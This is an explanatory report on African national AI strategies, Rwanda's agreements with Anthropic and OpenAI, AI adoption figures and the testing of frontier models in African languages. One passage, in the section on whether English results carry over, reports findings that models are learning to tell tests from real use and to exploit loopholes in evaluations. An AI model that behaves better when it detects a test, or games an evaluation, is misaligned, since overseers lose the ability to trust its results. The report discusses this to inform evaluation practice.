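# National AI strategies and frontier-model deployment in African countries, and what they mean for model evaluation

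## Models, evaluations and the ways models reach African users

The African Union released a Continental AI Strategy in July 2024, and a growing number of its members have published national AI strategies, which set goals and name responsible bodies but usually have no legal force. Some governments have also signed AI contracts. Large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text to write replies to users' requests, have reached clinics, schools and ministries. In Rwanda, they did so through agreements with the American companies Anthropic and OpenAI. The people who test these models for safety work mostly in English and mostly outside Africa.

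A test shows how a model behaved in one language, on one task, in one setting. A nurse who types a question in Kinyarwanda, Rwanda's national language, may be using the same model under conditions the testers never tried. The practical problem is working out which test results still hold for her and which need to be checked again.

### Models and tests

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time, and it usually comes from one of a few large companies. When a lawyer in Nairobi uses OpenAI's ChatGPT, her text goes to a model on the company's servers. She cannot inspect that model, but she could inspect an open-weight one, because anyone can download its parameters (the "weights", the numbers that training adjusts), run a copy and change it. The Ugandan developer Ernest Mwebaze did this with a model from the Chinese company Alibaba to build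 a system called Sunflower. *中国AI模型在非洲市场获青睐* (张, 2026), an article for a Chinese state newspaper, reports that Sunflower now gives farmers weather information and advice in their own languages.

Model evaluation is the systematic testing of a model's capabilities and safety. A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, for example whether it can work out the right malaria dose for a 14-kilogram child. A safety evaluation measures whether it behaves acceptably, for example whether it refuses to help a user poison a relative. In a clinic the two overlap, because misreading the child's weight in Kinyarwanda is a capability failure that also endangers the child.

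Much of this testing relies on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule. The benchmark MMMLU has the same knowledge questions in 14 languages, including Arabic, Swahili and Yoruba. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) uses it as evidence that models have improved in languages other than English. But the report's chart has a single line for all 14 languages, so good results in German and Spanish can hide a poor one in Yoruba. MMMLU does not include Hausa, Amharic or Kinyarwanda.

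Safety tests often count how many requests a model refuses. A model should refuse someone who asks in Hausa how to lace food with pesticide, but it should answer a farmer who asks in Hausa how much of the same pesticide to spray on cowpeas. Refusing the farmer would be an over-refusal. Testers need both kinds of prompt, because a model that refused everything would score perfectly on a test with only harmful requests.

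Two further tools, guardrail models and LLM judges, are themselves models and have their own language problems. A guardrail model labels prompts or answers as safe or unsafe. A Kenyan bank might place one in front of its customer chatbot, but if the guardrail was trained on English examples, it may miss a scam written in Sheng, the Nairobi mixture of Swahili and English. An LLM judge is a language model that grades another model's answers. Testers like judges because finding people who can grade ten thousand answers in Wolof is slow and expensive. But a judge that reads Wolof badly will also grade badly, and testers can't tell this from the final score.

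Wolof is a low-resource language, one with little digital text or labelled data for training and testing models. So are most of the dozens of languages that Mwebaze had to cover in Uganda. A language with more speakers doesn't always have more data. Hausa has many times more speakers than Czech but far less text online.

### Do English results carry over?

Newer models sometimes close the gap between English and other languages, and the clearest numbers come from Asia. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) includes the scores of three OpenAI models on South Korea's university entrance exam. GPT-3.5 got 16 out of 100, although it placed around the 70th to 80th percentile on the comparable exam in English. GPT-4o got 75, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, got 100. On MMLU, the English benchmark behind MMMLU, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 20 points lower in Japanese than in English, and GPT-4o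 scored 9 points lower. On a harder version of MMLU, GPT-5 scored 87% in Japanese and 85% in English.

A Korean school that relied on English results in 2023 would have made a bad mistake, but one that did so in late 2025 would have been fine. Microsoft calls the Korean case an encouraging signal for languages with little presence in training data, while conceding that Korean is not a low-resource language. That concession matters more than the encouragement, because Korean has a great deal of digital text and South Korea has the most paying ChatGPT subscribers after the United States. Luganda has neither advantage, so until someone tests a model in Luganda, its English score gives only a guess at how well it will perform.

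These are also exam scores, so they don't measure whether a model refuses dangerous requests. A model could score equally well on chemistry exams in two languages but refuse a dangerous chemistry question in only one of them.

Even a careful evaluation in the right language may not describe what happens in the clinic, because a model may behave better when it detects a test. The Standard, a Kenyan newspaper, covered a meeting in Kenya on the International AI Safety Report 2026, a scientific assessment for policymakers. According to findings presented there, models are becoming able to tell a test from real use and can exploit loopholes in evaluations. The remedy is to monitor real use as well, which depends on who can see it.

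### Four routes to the user

The most familiar route is a public app, such as ChatGPT or the free chatbot from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The company can test the model before release and chooses which languages to test it in. Government testing bodies in the United States and Britain have also examined some models before release, by arrangement with the companies. A researcher in Accra normally starts on release day, with the same access as any other user: she can send prompts and read the replies. She can still learn a lot that way, but the company can replace the model at any time, and her results then apply to a model the app no longer uses.

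In other cases, a government ministry or a foundation signs an agreement with a company, and teachers or health workers receive accounts or a finished tool. The buyer could make local testing a condition of signing, in the national language and with local clinicians as graders. It has a strong reason to do so, because the eventual users have no say in the agreement. According to the technology news site iAfrica, Ayantola Alayange, a researcher at the Global Center on AI Governance, made this point about Rwanda's deal with Anthropic, asking readers to imagine how many people "will be forced to use that technology".

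African governments have some bargaining power with foreign technology companies, even though the continent has 18% of the world's people and less than 1% of its data-centre capacity. The draft AI policies of Nigeria, Egypt and Kenya treat dependence on American technology companies as a threat to security and sovereignty. iAfrica describes how Ghana, Nigeria and Zambia rejected US-linked health-data agreements that would have moved citizens' data abroad, and how a $1 billion data centre planned by Microsoft and the company G42 stalled when Kenya would not commit to the computing purchases they wanted. A government that can refuse deals over data and purchases could presumably also refuse one that doesn't let it test the models. Without a clause on testing, its experts get the same access as any paying customer.

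On the third route a local firm builds a product on top of a company's model. Yotu Health, a Kenyan phone app, helps people track their blood sugar and keep to their medication schedule, and China Daily (2026) reports that its makers used Atoms, a model from the Chinese company DeepWisdom. Whoever tested Atoms did not thereby test Yotu Health. The app adds its own instructions and its own users, some of them diabetic and perhaps writing in a mixture of languages. Only the local firm can test that whole combination before launch. It can send the underlying model as many prompts as it can pay for, though it may have no view of the model's training, and a start-up may not have the money for doctors to grade the answers. (China Daily presents Yotu Health as a case of open-source AI, so the border with the next route is blurry.)

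Downloaded open-weight models are the fourth route. Sentai Simons, a Kenyan entrepreneur, adapted a Chinese model with about a million legal files to build JibuDocs, which turns paper legal records into searchable databases. Xinhua's *Chinese open-source AI helps African innovators cut costs, develop local solutions* (2026) gives the cost as roughly $25,000, against Simons's estimate of more than $1 million for a commercial service such as Anthropic's Claude. Both the estimate and the outlet, a Chinese state news agency, call for some caution, but the gap is so large that it would probably remain even if the figures were considerably off.

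This route gives the best access for testing. Anyone with the hardware can examine the model from the inside, and a downloaded copy does not change without warning. Before he built Sunflower, Mwebaze tried American and Chinese models on Uganda's languages. 张 reported that Alibaba's did better than models related to Meta's and Google's and cost less. This is a rare case of a local developer testing in local languages before deployment, though he compared language ability and cost. Safety is harder to assess because further training on local data can weaken the refusals that the original maker trained in. The maker's safety results may therefore not describe the adapted copy, and the maker has no way of knowing that the copy exists, so any duty to test again falls on small developers.

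### How many people use AI

The best figures that compare countries come from Microsoft, which estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product in a given period. Its table for the first quarter of 2026 includes 46 African countries. Five of them, with the world figure for comparison:

| Country | First half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
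| South Africa | 19.3% | 21.1% | 23.1% |
| Egypt | 12.5% | 13.4% | 14.8% |
| Nigeria | 8.7% | 9.3% | 10.1% |
| Kenya | 7.8% | 8.1% | 8.7% |
| Rwanda | 6.0% | 6.3% | 7.2% |
| World | 15.1% | 16.3% | 17.8% |

South Africa is the only African country above the world average. Rwanda, which has two company agreements, has the lowest figure of the 46. EFE's *El 18,8 % de la población en edad de trabajar* (2026) reports that the world share had reached 18.8% by June 2026, with 28.8% in the Global North and 16.2% in the Global South.

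According to The Standard, the International AI Safety Report 2026 put adoption across Africa below 10%. That is now slightly out of date, as 29 of the 46 countries in Microsoft's table are above 10%, though 16 of those are under 11%.

One should not lean hard on the decimals. Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Diffusion*, explain how Microsoft arrives at them. The raw material is data from Windows computers whose owners agree to share it, and the basic formula is:

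AI user share = (share of Microsoft users who use AI) × (share of people with a computer or tablet) × (mobile scaling factor)

In a hypothetical country where 30% of Windows users use AI and 20% of people have a computer or tablet, desktop AI users make up 6% of the population. Misra and colleagues assume that people split their AI use between phone and computer as they split the rest of their internet use, so if phones carry twice as much web traffic as computers, they infer that 12% of the population uses AI on a phone. Subtracting an estimated overlap (6% of 12%, or 0.7%) gives 17.3%. Most of that figure comes from phone use that nobody observed. The team admits that the assumption is difficult to validate, and it is a strong one in countries where most people go online only by phone.

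The team also pools countries with little data. Burundi, Eritrea, Ethiopia, Somalia, South Sudan, Sudan, Tanzania and Uganda share one East African estimate. Nigeria, Africa's most populous country, has the same figures as eleven other West African countries in every period, which suggests that its figures are also a regional average.

Estimates of AI use in Kenya differ widely. *Kenya Records World's Highest AI Usage at 97.5%* (Whitehead, 2026) compares Microsoft's figure of 8.7% with a survey in which 97.5% of online adults had used at least one AI tool in the past month. Part of the gap arises because Microsoft's figure is a share of all working-age people, while the survey covered only people who were online. In Zambia, Microsoft's 2025 figure was 12% of working-age people but 34% of those with internet access, according to TechnoMag's *Zimbabwe Not On Top 10 African Countries With The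 Fastest AI Adoption*. Even tripling Kenya's figure would bring it only to about 26%, so the rest of the gap probably comes from who answers online surveys and from phone use that Microsoft's method misses.

Nigeria shows the same split. Nairametrics' *Microsoft warns Africa risks becoming AI consumer, cites weak adoption* (2026) reports a survey by Google and the polling firm Ipsos that found AI use in Nigeria well above a global average of 62%, and a World Bank finding that Nigeria's formal businesses use AI about as much as American ones. Most likely, AI use is common among connected city dwellers and formal firms and rare among everyone else. If so, a rural health programme would put models in front of many people who have never used one, and evaluators would learn little about them from tests with experienced users.

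In developing countries, the share of AI use that goes to self-study and new skills is 29.2% above the world average, and the share that goes to homework and academic help is 32.3% above. These figures cover the whole Global South and come from VietNamNet's *Việt Nam đứng sau một nước Đông Nam Á*, which draws on Microsoft's report for the second quarter of 2026. If they hold for Africa, safety testing should give more weight to wrong answers to schoolchildren than it usually does.

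Evidence on the use of Chinese models in Africa is patchy. Microsoft estimated in January 2026 that use of DeepSeek was two to four times as high in Africa as in other regions, and attributed this to its free chatbot, its open licence and promotion with partners such as the Chinese telecoms company Huawei. Human Progress' *China's AI Is Surging Across Africa* quotes a New York Times passage about "thousands of developers across Africa" who had turned to Chinese models within a year. The firmer figures are worldwide. Chinese open models' share of use on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to more than 400 models, rose from under a quarter to about half in a year, 张 reported from a New York Times analysis. The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025* reports that 63% of the newly adapted models that developers uploaded to the model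 library Hugging Face in September 2025 were based on Chinese models.

None of these measures counts the use of downloaded models inside local products. Microsoft's data record visits to AI sites such as ChatGPT, so a Ugandan farmer who gets a forecast through Sunflower probably does not count as an AI user.

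## What the national AI strategies say about testing

By April 2026, 17 of the African Union's 55 members had adopted a national AI strategy. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, lists them in *AI governance in Africa*, a case study that grew out of a March 2026 meeting in Nairobi of officials from 12 African governments. A government can use its strategy to name a body that will test AI models, give it money and a deadline, choose the languages for testing, and tell foreign companies what they must provide. South Africa's draft policy did much of this, but the communications minister withdrew it after 16 days because some of the papers in its reference list did not exist.

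### Which countries have a strategy

| Year of adoption | Countries |
|---|---|
| 2018 | Mauritius |
| 2020 | Egypt (second edition in 2025) |
| 2022 | Rwanda, Tunisia |
| 2023 | Benin, Ghana, Senegal, Zimbabwe |
| 2024 | Algeria, Ethiopia, Mauritania, Zambia |
| 2025 | Côte d'Ivoire, Kenya, Lesotho, Libya, Nigeria |
| 2026 | Zimbabwe (new strategy) |
| Still drafting in 2026 | Gabon, Malawi, Mozambique, South Africa, Togo, Uganda |

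The dated rows follow the OECD. Zimbabwe appears under both 2023 and 2026, so the 18 entries cover 17 countries. The OECD also lists Lesotho both as a 2025 adopter and among the countries still working on a strategy. A mid-2026 survey of the continent in The Independent (Uganda) described Lesotho as still working on one, so the correct count may be 16.

The strategies' dates are also uncertain. The OECD dates Ghana's strategy to 2023, the year on a document that covers 2023 to 2033, but The Independent reports that Ghana launched its strategy in April 2026. Ghana either launched a three-year-old document or rewrote it first. Zimbabwe's cabinet approved the country's new strategy in October 2025 and President Emmerson Mnangagwa launched it in March 2026, so a tracker could reasonably use either year. The OECD dates Côte d'Ivoire's strategy to 2025 in its table and 2024 in its reference list.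 Its link for Mauritania leads to a file with "Draft" in the name.

Other counts are much lower because they use a narrower definition. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) wrote of "the few other African countries" with national AI policies and gave Egypt, Rwanda, Mauritius and Zambia as examples. Strictly, a strategy sets goals, a policy sets out how ministries should act, and a law binds companies. Governments use "strategy" and "policy" loosely. Rwanda's entry in the OECD list, for example, is called the National AI Policy.

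Kenya has a strategy for 2025 to 2030, a draft policy that treats dependence on American technology companies as a security threat, and an Artificial Intelligence Bill introduced in 2026. According to The Independent, the bill would set rules for developing, deploying and overseeing AI systems and define each regulator's role. Of the three documents, only the bill could oblige a company to give its test results to a Kenyan authority.

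Some of the strategies are also old or close to expiring. Mauritius published its strategy four years before ChatGPT was released and planned to update it in 2026. Zambia's runs from 2024 to the end of December 2026.

Gabon and Mozambique may be the next to adopt a national AI strategy. In Gabon, a three-day workshop that ended on 30 September 2026 identified 22 challenges and made 36 recommendations, Gabon Media Time's *Économie numérique* (2026) reports. The experts there asked for permanent human supervision of sensitive uses of AI. *Gabon Moves to Finalise National AI Strategy for 2026–2030* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that officials and development partners reviewed the draft strategy in late November. Mozambique finished its public consultation in June. A new National Artificial Intelligence Commission must review the final text before it goes to the Council of Ministers.

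### What governments have committed to

The OECD also sorted examples of what governments are doing into four areas: computing infrastructure, skills, governance frameworks and data. None of the examples is a test of a model. Skills has the most examples. Ghana has a programme to train a million coders, Egypt starts AI training in the fourth grade, and Kenya has a nationwide AI curriculum. Governance frameworks has only two, Egypt's National AI Governance Framework and Rwanda's National AI Ethics Guidelines.

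The next table gives the measure closest to testing for each government, according to the OECD, The Independent and the Zimbabwean and South African sources below.

| Government | Document | Measure closest to testing |
|---|---|---|
| African Union | Continental AI Strategy, 2024 | Call for an African Charter on Trustworthy AI |
| Egypt | Second strategy, 2025–2030 | National AI Governance Framework |
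| Ghana | Strategy, 2023–2033 | Governance structures to guide deployment and manage risk |
| Kenya | Strategy, 2025–2030 | Separate AI Bill on oversight and regulators' duties |
| Nigeria | Strategy, 2025 | Curated local data and models for priority sectors |
| Rwanda | National AI Policy, 2022 | National AI Ethics Guidelines |
| Zimbabwe | Strategy, 2026–2030 | Regulatory sandbox under the telecoms regulator |
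| Mozambique | Draft strategy | Regulatory sandboxes in several sectors |
| South Africa | Draft policy, withdrawn | Authority to audit and certify AI systems |

Guidelines and charters state values, which testers must turn into something they can score. Zimbabwe's planned governance framework would require AI systems to promote social cohesion and collective well-being, iAfrica reports. This requirement comes from Ubuntu, the southern African philosophy that puts the good of the community first. To test a chatbot against Ubuntu, evaluators would have to write, say, 300 prompts in Shona and Ndebele about land disputes and election violence, then decide which answers fail. Reasonable people would disagree about some of them. This is slow work for linguists and lawyers, and a strategy that states only the principle leaves all of it undone.

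Zimbabwe's strategy has some concrete parts that a tester could use. A state fund will invest alongside private investors in "certified" AI start-ups, so somebody will presumably have to examine their products. If that examination included those 300 prompts, Zimbabwe would have an evaluation tied to state investment. The strategy also provides for a national computing and data platform, a National AI Council and an implementation office. Business Times' *Govt unveils national AI strategy* also mentions a National Digital Regulatory Committee under the telecoms regulator, POTRAZ.

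Published accounts of the timetable differ. iAfrica describes a foundation phase in the first 100 days of 2026, an 18-month phase to build infrastructure and start the main programmes, and expansion until 2030. Mnangagwa launched the strategy on 13 March, the 72nd of those 100 days. Business Times' *Strategy without statute* puts foundations in 2025 and 2026, core applications in 2027 and 2028, and "maturation" after that. The sandbox should be running by about October 2027 on iAfrica's timetable.

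Foreign models are the hardest for any government on the list to regulate. The OECD acknowledges that governments have few ways to influence AI systems that companies build and run abroad, and names taxes on local revenue and conditions for market access as two of them. A requirement to test in local languages would be a condition for market access. A ministry could enforce it on its own contracts by refusing to sign, but enforcing it against a public app such as ChatGPT would require a threat to block the app, which few governments would make over missing Hausa test results.

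The African Union cannot impose such conditions on its members or on companies, but it could lower the cost of testing. Swahili is spoken in Kenya, Tanzania, Uganda and elsewhere, and a good set of Swahili safety prompts costs the same to produce whether one health ministry uses it or five do. The OECD recommends regional work on shared benchmarks and standards for much the same reason, and notes that the research community Masakhane already builds open benchmarks for African languages. Under the charter that the union's strategy calls for, governments could at least agree to accept each other's test results.

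### Sandboxes

A regulatory sandbox is a supervised trial under relaxed rules. Typically a firm applies with a product that existing rules would block or make very expensive to launch. The regulator lifts some of the rules for a limited time and number of customers, and watches what happens. It then decides whether the firm may launch, must make changes or must stop. The firm gets to customers sooner, and the regulator sees data that the firm would otherwise keep to itself.

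POTRAZ will run Zimbabwe's sandbox, the Innovation Crucible, which will give start-ups what iAfrica calls temporary regulatory flexibility. The first group should be five to seven financial technology and telecoms firms. Mozambique's plan focuses more on finding problems. Lourino Chemane, who chairs the national ICT institute, wants regulators and developers to test AI systems together before wide release and look for risks in safety, data use, accountability and performance. The plan covers health, education, farming, energy, climate monitoring, finance and public administration. The sandbox will come late for banking, since Rogério Zandamela, the governor of the Bank of Mozambique, said in June 2026 that AI was already used in payments, fraud detection and customer services.

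None of these sandboxes appears to have tested a frontier model. Mozambique's exists only in a draft. Senegal is considering one as part of its start-up policy, and the OECD described it as not yet operational. South Africa's would have been for start-ups and small firms, but it was dropped along with the draft policy. The planned first group of participants in Zimbabwe's sandbox includes no AI laboratory.

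I would not expect the big laboratories to apply, either.

Regulatory sandboxes attract companies by relaxing rules, so OpenAI or Google has little reason to join one in a country without an AI law.

A sandbox could still produce useful tests of a frontier model through a local product built on it. Suppose a lender in Bulawayo builds a loan assistant on Claude and enters the Innovation Crucible. If POTRAZ asks for transcripts in Ndebele and has speakers grade them, it will learn how the assistant explains interest rates to people who may never have borrowed before, and indirectly something about the underlying model. POTRAZ would have to publish the results so that the next clinic or bank using the same model can learn from them, and repeat the test when the laboratory updates the model, which may happen before the trial is over.

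### South Africa's withdrawn draft

South Africa began work on an AI policy in 2020, according to iAfrica's *South Africa to Finalize National AI Policy by 2027*, and published a framework in August 2024. In February 2026 the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) reported that the government had chosen to work through several existing regulators instead of a single AI regulator. The 86-page *Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026), from South Africa's Department of Communications and Digital Technologies, appeared in the Government Gazette on 10 April. It did give roles to existing regulators, but it also proposed a good many new bodies:

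| Proposed body | Task |
|---|---|
| National AI Commission or Office | Coordinate policy and its implementation |
| AI Regulatory Authority | Monitor compliance, audit AI systems, issue certificates |
| AI Ethics Board | Enforce ethical rules on bias, privacy and fairness |
| AI Ombudsperson | Let people challenge AI-driven decisions and get redress |
| National AI Safety Institute | Advance the science of AI safety, write guidelines and playbooks |
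| AI Insurance Superfund | Compensate people for harm when liability is unclear |

The Regulatory Authority would have been the main tester. However, the governance chapter also assigned audits to the Ethics Board, and a later chapter proposed an "independent oversight body" to certify high-stakes applications and open the audits to the public. It is unclear whether this body was a third auditor or one of the other two under a different name. The Safety Institute's job was research and guidance, and it had no explicit mandate to test models, although several countries have used that name for their testing bodies.

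The draft had one line on foreign models, which required providers based abroad to meet "local accountability standards" but left the standards for later. It also deferred rules for frontier models, stating that some "highly capable" models present unpredictable risks and would need separate regulatory thresholds and further policy. The draft therefore included an auditor and a principle, but no rule specifying what OpenAI would have to submit, or when.

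The department discussed languages mostly under culture. It wanted real-time translation across the country's 12 official languages, research into models for underserved African languages, and easier access for developers to the archives of public broadcasters. Its testing measures covered bias, human rights and gender but did not specify any language, so an auditor could have certified a benefits chatbot after testing it only in English, even if it regularly misunderstood isiXhosa.

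Tech Labari, a technology news site, counted seven new institutions in the draft, including an AI-powered monitoring centre, and headed its analysis "Seven Bodies, Zero Budget Lines". The department planned to begin designing the institutions and secure funding in the 2026/27 financial year, and to implement the rest in 2027/28. The plan was already late, because it had the policy finished in 2025/26 and the draft came out for comment ten days after that year ended. The department called the draft a work in progress and a "point of departure", and few governments estimate an institution's cost before they have decided to create it. But a public auditor can't test anything without a budget, so the earliest date for any audit was probably 2028.

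### The false references

The newspaper News24 found that several of the academic articles in the reference list were fictitious. *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (SAnews, 2026) reports that the communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the draft on 26 April, saying the failure had "compromised the integrity and credibility" of the document. He said the most plausible explanation was that AI-generated citations had been included without proper checks. DLA Piper puts the share of fictitious academic references at 10% or more, and *Government sets target for 'revised' AI policy* (Mzekandaba, 2026) puts the number at up to six. The two figures are consistent if the list had around 60 academic references.

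The Cabinet approved the withdrawal in June. By then the department had suspended two officials as a precaution, and Malatsi had appointed a panel of seven outside experts to review the text and replace the references.

Semafor's *South Africa withdraws AI policy over AI-generated sources* (2026) concluded that the episode raised questions about the state's ability to regulate AI. It does, specifically about the ability to do routine checks, since confirming that a journal article exists takes a minute or two and no technical training. The draft went through the department, a cluster of ministries and the Cabinet, and Malatsi told MPs that internal checks had flagged nothing, according to Reuters' *Hallucination-hit AI policy delayed to January 2027* (2026). He also acknowledged that nobody had disclosed the use of AI in compiling the references. Each office probably assumed that an earlier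 one had checked them.

The same thing could easily happen when a ministry buys a chatbot. The health department might assume that the vendor tested it in isiZulu, while the vendor assumes that the laboratory did, and the laboratory tested it in English. To address this, the draft would have required every institution that deploys AI to name an official accountable for it. If the department that wrote the draft had followed this rule, a named official would have been accountable for its references.

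The episode is much weaker evidence of whether South Africa could run a proper model evaluation. That would require people who can write prompts in several languages, recruit and train graders, and work out whether a difference between two scores is noise. The officials who compiled the bibliography would not be doing this work, and their mistake is no evidence about the skills of the country's computer scientists and linguists.

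Outsiders caught the error within 16 days of publication because anyone could read the document and look up its references. Malatsi told MPs that until then people had not widely contested the substance of the policy, which is true, but they had had little time to do so. Wrong answers from a clinical chatbot don't get the same scrutiny because they appear in private conversations that News24 reporters cannot search, often in languages that few journalists at national papers read. A state that relies on outsiders to find its AI errors will therefore find those in clinics later than those in published documents, if it finds them at all.

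### Two timetables

In May 2026 the department expected to bring a revised policy to Cabinet by November and publish it for comment in January 2027. By late October the schedule had slipped, and Cabinet will now get the policy by March 2027, with public comment only after that, according to van Rooyen (2026) in *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline*. ITWeb's *President gives govt 90 days to develop AI action plan* reports that the department still aims to finish in the 2026/27 financial year, which ends on 31 March 2027. That looks impossible, because the first draft had a 60-day comment period and a similar one starting in March would run into May.

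*SA Officials Fail to Brief Parliament on AI Policy Redraft* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that on 17 November officials told Parliament's communications committee they had no mandate to brief it on the new draft, and that MPs began to discuss a dedicated AI act.

Three days later President Cyril Ramaphosa, back from a week in Silicon Valley, promised a national AI action plan within 90 days, by 18 February 2027. He intends to outline it in his State of the Nation Address that month. A small team under the Presidency will write it. The plan has four priorities: AI in public services, investment in data centres, local AI skills and access to advanced technology, and preparation for the risks. Ramaphosa wants the team to find uses that the state can introduce quickly in education, healthcare, farming and public administration. *South Africa to Draft National AI Action Plan in 90 Days* (Whitehead,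 2026) reports that he also called for "independent evaluation".

ITWeb could not establish how the plan will fit with the policy. On the current schedule, the plan for using AI in clinics and schools will be ready before Cabinet has seen the policy for governing it. If the Presidency's team wants independent evaluation, it will have to write the terms itself, naming an evaluator and the languages for each project, because there will be no regulatory authority to do it.

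### New bodies or existing regulators

Zimbabwe "has completed the easier stage" of AI governance by publishing a strategy, according to African Law Matters' *Strategy Without Statute*, but still needs legislation, enforcement and institutional readiness. The OECD lists problems that support this view for much of the continent: governments lack specialists, trained people leave, development aid is falling, and money for monitoring and maintaining AI systems often runs out after the pilot phase, when a model starts to reach large numbers of people. On this view, each new strategy adds promises that governments lack the staff to keep, and South Africa's long list of bodies was an extreme case.

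The opposing view, which the OECD shares, is that governments can start with the regulators they have. Most African countries already have laws on data protection, consumer protection and cybersecurity, and rules for sectors such as banking and health. The OECD argues that strengthening these is often more feasible than writing an AI law, and that existing regulators can build up technical skills as they go. In South Africa, a parliamentary researcher proposed in November that existing regulators form a forum, which would avoid the need for a new regulator. iAfrica's *South Africa's AI policy reset is a chance to build the rules*, an opinion piece, makes a similar argument based on existing rules. The country's data-protection act, POPIA, already restricts certain fully automated decisions about people, and the corporate governance code King V recommends that boards take responsibility for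 the results of AI.

Existing law covers some cases better than others. If a bank's AI system turns down a loan with no human involved, POPIA probably applies, and the customer can complain to a regulator. But if a nurse in KwaZulu-Natal asks a chatbot in isiZulu for a child's dose and gets a wrong number, data-protection law offers very little protection. The nurse makes the decision about the child, she may not have typed in any personal information, and the law barely covers answers that are simply wrong. A health regulator could step in if it treated the chatbot as a medical device, but the withdrawn draft did not include one in its list of existing regulators with a role in AI. It listed the data-protection, communications, competition and environmental regulators, and the state research council.

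Existing regulators have the legal authority, but the OECD says that their technical capacity to assess AI-specific risks remains limited. A data-protection office can demand documents from a company, and its lawyers will know whether the documents are complete, but they will probably not know whether a score of 91% on a machine-translated benchmark means anything. Both views therefore require a government to hire people who can test models. They differ over whether to build an institution around those people first.

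An auditor can test a frontier model without knowing how it works inside, for example by asking it 2,000 questions in Sesotho and having nurses mark the answers. Regulators approve medicines on trial results even when nobody fully understands the mechanism. The department's drafters came close to this position when they advised the state not to reject every system whose workings are opaque. In November, some MPs doubted that anyone can audit complex AI at all. Their doubt is reasonable if an audit has to explain how the model works inside, because nobody can yet reliably work out a frontier model's reasoning from its parameters.

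That kind of audit needs no new authority. A health ministry could pay a university to do it before signing a contract, and a forum of regulators could share the results. Existing regulators therefore seem sufficient, at first, to oversee data and automated decisions and to require test results in public contracts. Judging the quality of those results takes more than existing regulators, and a small shared testing team with its own budget would help more with that than six new bodies.

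Waiting also carries a risk. According to the iAfrica piece, if South Africa does not set its own terms, it will absorb other people's, above all those of the European Union's AI Act. The Act's obligations for high-risk systems now start in December 2027 and August 2028, and European customers will pass them on to South African suppliers through contracts. A Johannesburg firm that sells to Germany would then have a commercial reason to test its product against European requirements but not in Sesotho.

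## Rwanda's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI

Two programmes are bringing frontier models into Rwanda's public services. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, signed a three-year memorandum of understanding with the government on 17 February 2026, covering health, education and the government's own software developers. A month earlier, OpenAI and the Gates Foundation launched Horizon1000, a $50 million programme to bring AI tools to 1,000 African primary care clinics by 2028, starting in Rwanda. The public terms of both are short announcements that contain very little about testing.

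### Claude for teachers and students

Anthropic's work in Rwanda began with education. In November 2025 the company, the Rwandan government and ALX, which trains young Africans for technology jobs, launched a learning companion called Chidi that runs on Claude. Chidi is supposed to guide students with questions. For example, a student who asks it to solve an equation should get a question about the first step.

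*ALX, Anthropic, and The Government of Rwanda Launch Landmark AI Learning Initiative*, from Rwanda's Ministry of Education, describes two phases. In the first, ALX gave Chidi to its own learners across Africa. In the second, up to 2,000 Rwandan educators and some civil servants take an ALX course on using AI to plan lessons and do office work, and universities and colleges try out Chidi. Graduates of the course get a year of Claude Pro, the paid version of the chatbot, or of Claude Code, a tool for writing software.

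Rwanda pays nothing for this. Anthropic covers the cost of running the model, ALX provides the training, and the ministries give policy guidance and access to schools. The free access lasts only a year, and the announcement does not specify who pays for a teacher's second year.

The education minister, Joseph Nsengimana, promised to "assess this pilot based on measurable improvements" and to expand whatever proves effective. This is the closest either programme's published terms come to a commitment to evaluation. He did not name the improvements, and the choice matters because Chidi could save teachers three hours a week on lesson plans while students learn no more than before. A working group from ALX, Anthropic and the government will write up the lessons of the pilot, so the suppliers will help evaluate their own product.

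The announcement does not name which languages Chidi works in. It lists "localized African language models" among possible later developments, along with a version of Chidi for schools, so the pilot presumably uses Claude as it is. That may be good enough for university students, who mostly study in English. Younger pupils are more likely to explain a mistake in Kinyarwanda, and Chidi would need to understand the explanation to correct it.

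### The memorandum

The 2026 memorandum included the existing education partnership and added government and health. Government developer teams will use Claude and Claude Code and receive training and free credits for building Claude into their own programs. Anthropic will also support the health ministry's plan to eliminate cervical cancer and its efforts to reduce malaria and maternal deaths.

Coding is the clearest of these tasks and probably the easiest to test. Software that Claude helped to write can go through the same checks as any other software, and Kinyarwanda matters little until someone translates the menus. A mistake could still hurt people who have never used AI, for instance if a clinic's system lost the record of a patient's allergies.

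The health part of the memorandum is much vaguer. Anthropic and Rwanda's Ministry of ICT and Innovation each published a summary, the ministry's titled *Government of Rwanda and Anthropic strengthen partnership*, and neither names a health tool or says who would use one. Support for the cervical cancer plan could mean a chatbot that answers women's questions about screening, or a program that finds women who missed an appointment. The chatbot would need testing in Kinyarwanda with nurses as graders, while the program could be tested just by checking its list against the clinic's records.

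At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January, Paula Ingabire, Rwanda's minister of ICT and innovation, said she was talking to Anthropic about a "health intelligence platform" that would feed into national planning and help the government allocate resources (Cullinan, 2026, *Gates and OpenAI Team Up to Pilot AI Solutions*). Officials would be its main users, and testers could check its forecasts against what happened.

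The two summaries also give slightly different versions of Ingabire's statement. Anthropic's includes the aim to "advance health outcomes", while the ministry's mentions only education and public services. Both summaries list health as one of the three areas, so the difference may just be editing, but it would also fit a health programme that was still undecided when the parties signed.

### Horizon1000

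OpenAI supplies the technology and expertise for Horizon1000, and the Gates Foundation oversees the rollout with African governments (Nation Media Group, 2026). Jerving (2026), in *Low-resource nations may leapfrog wealthier ones in using AI for health*, gives the commitment as "up to" $50 million. That comes to at most $50,000 per clinic, and part of it will arrive as technology and technical support instead of cash.

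GeekWire lists the tasks as patient intake, triage (deciding who needs care first), follow-up, referrals and access to medical information in local languages. OpenAI's *Horizon 1000* (2026) adds help with complex clinical guidelines and paperwork. Bill Gates, who chairs the foundation, said in Davos that a patient could talk to an AI application before going to the clinic. The doctor would receive a summary of that conversation, the AI would produce a transcript of the visit, and the patient could ask the AI further questions afterwards.

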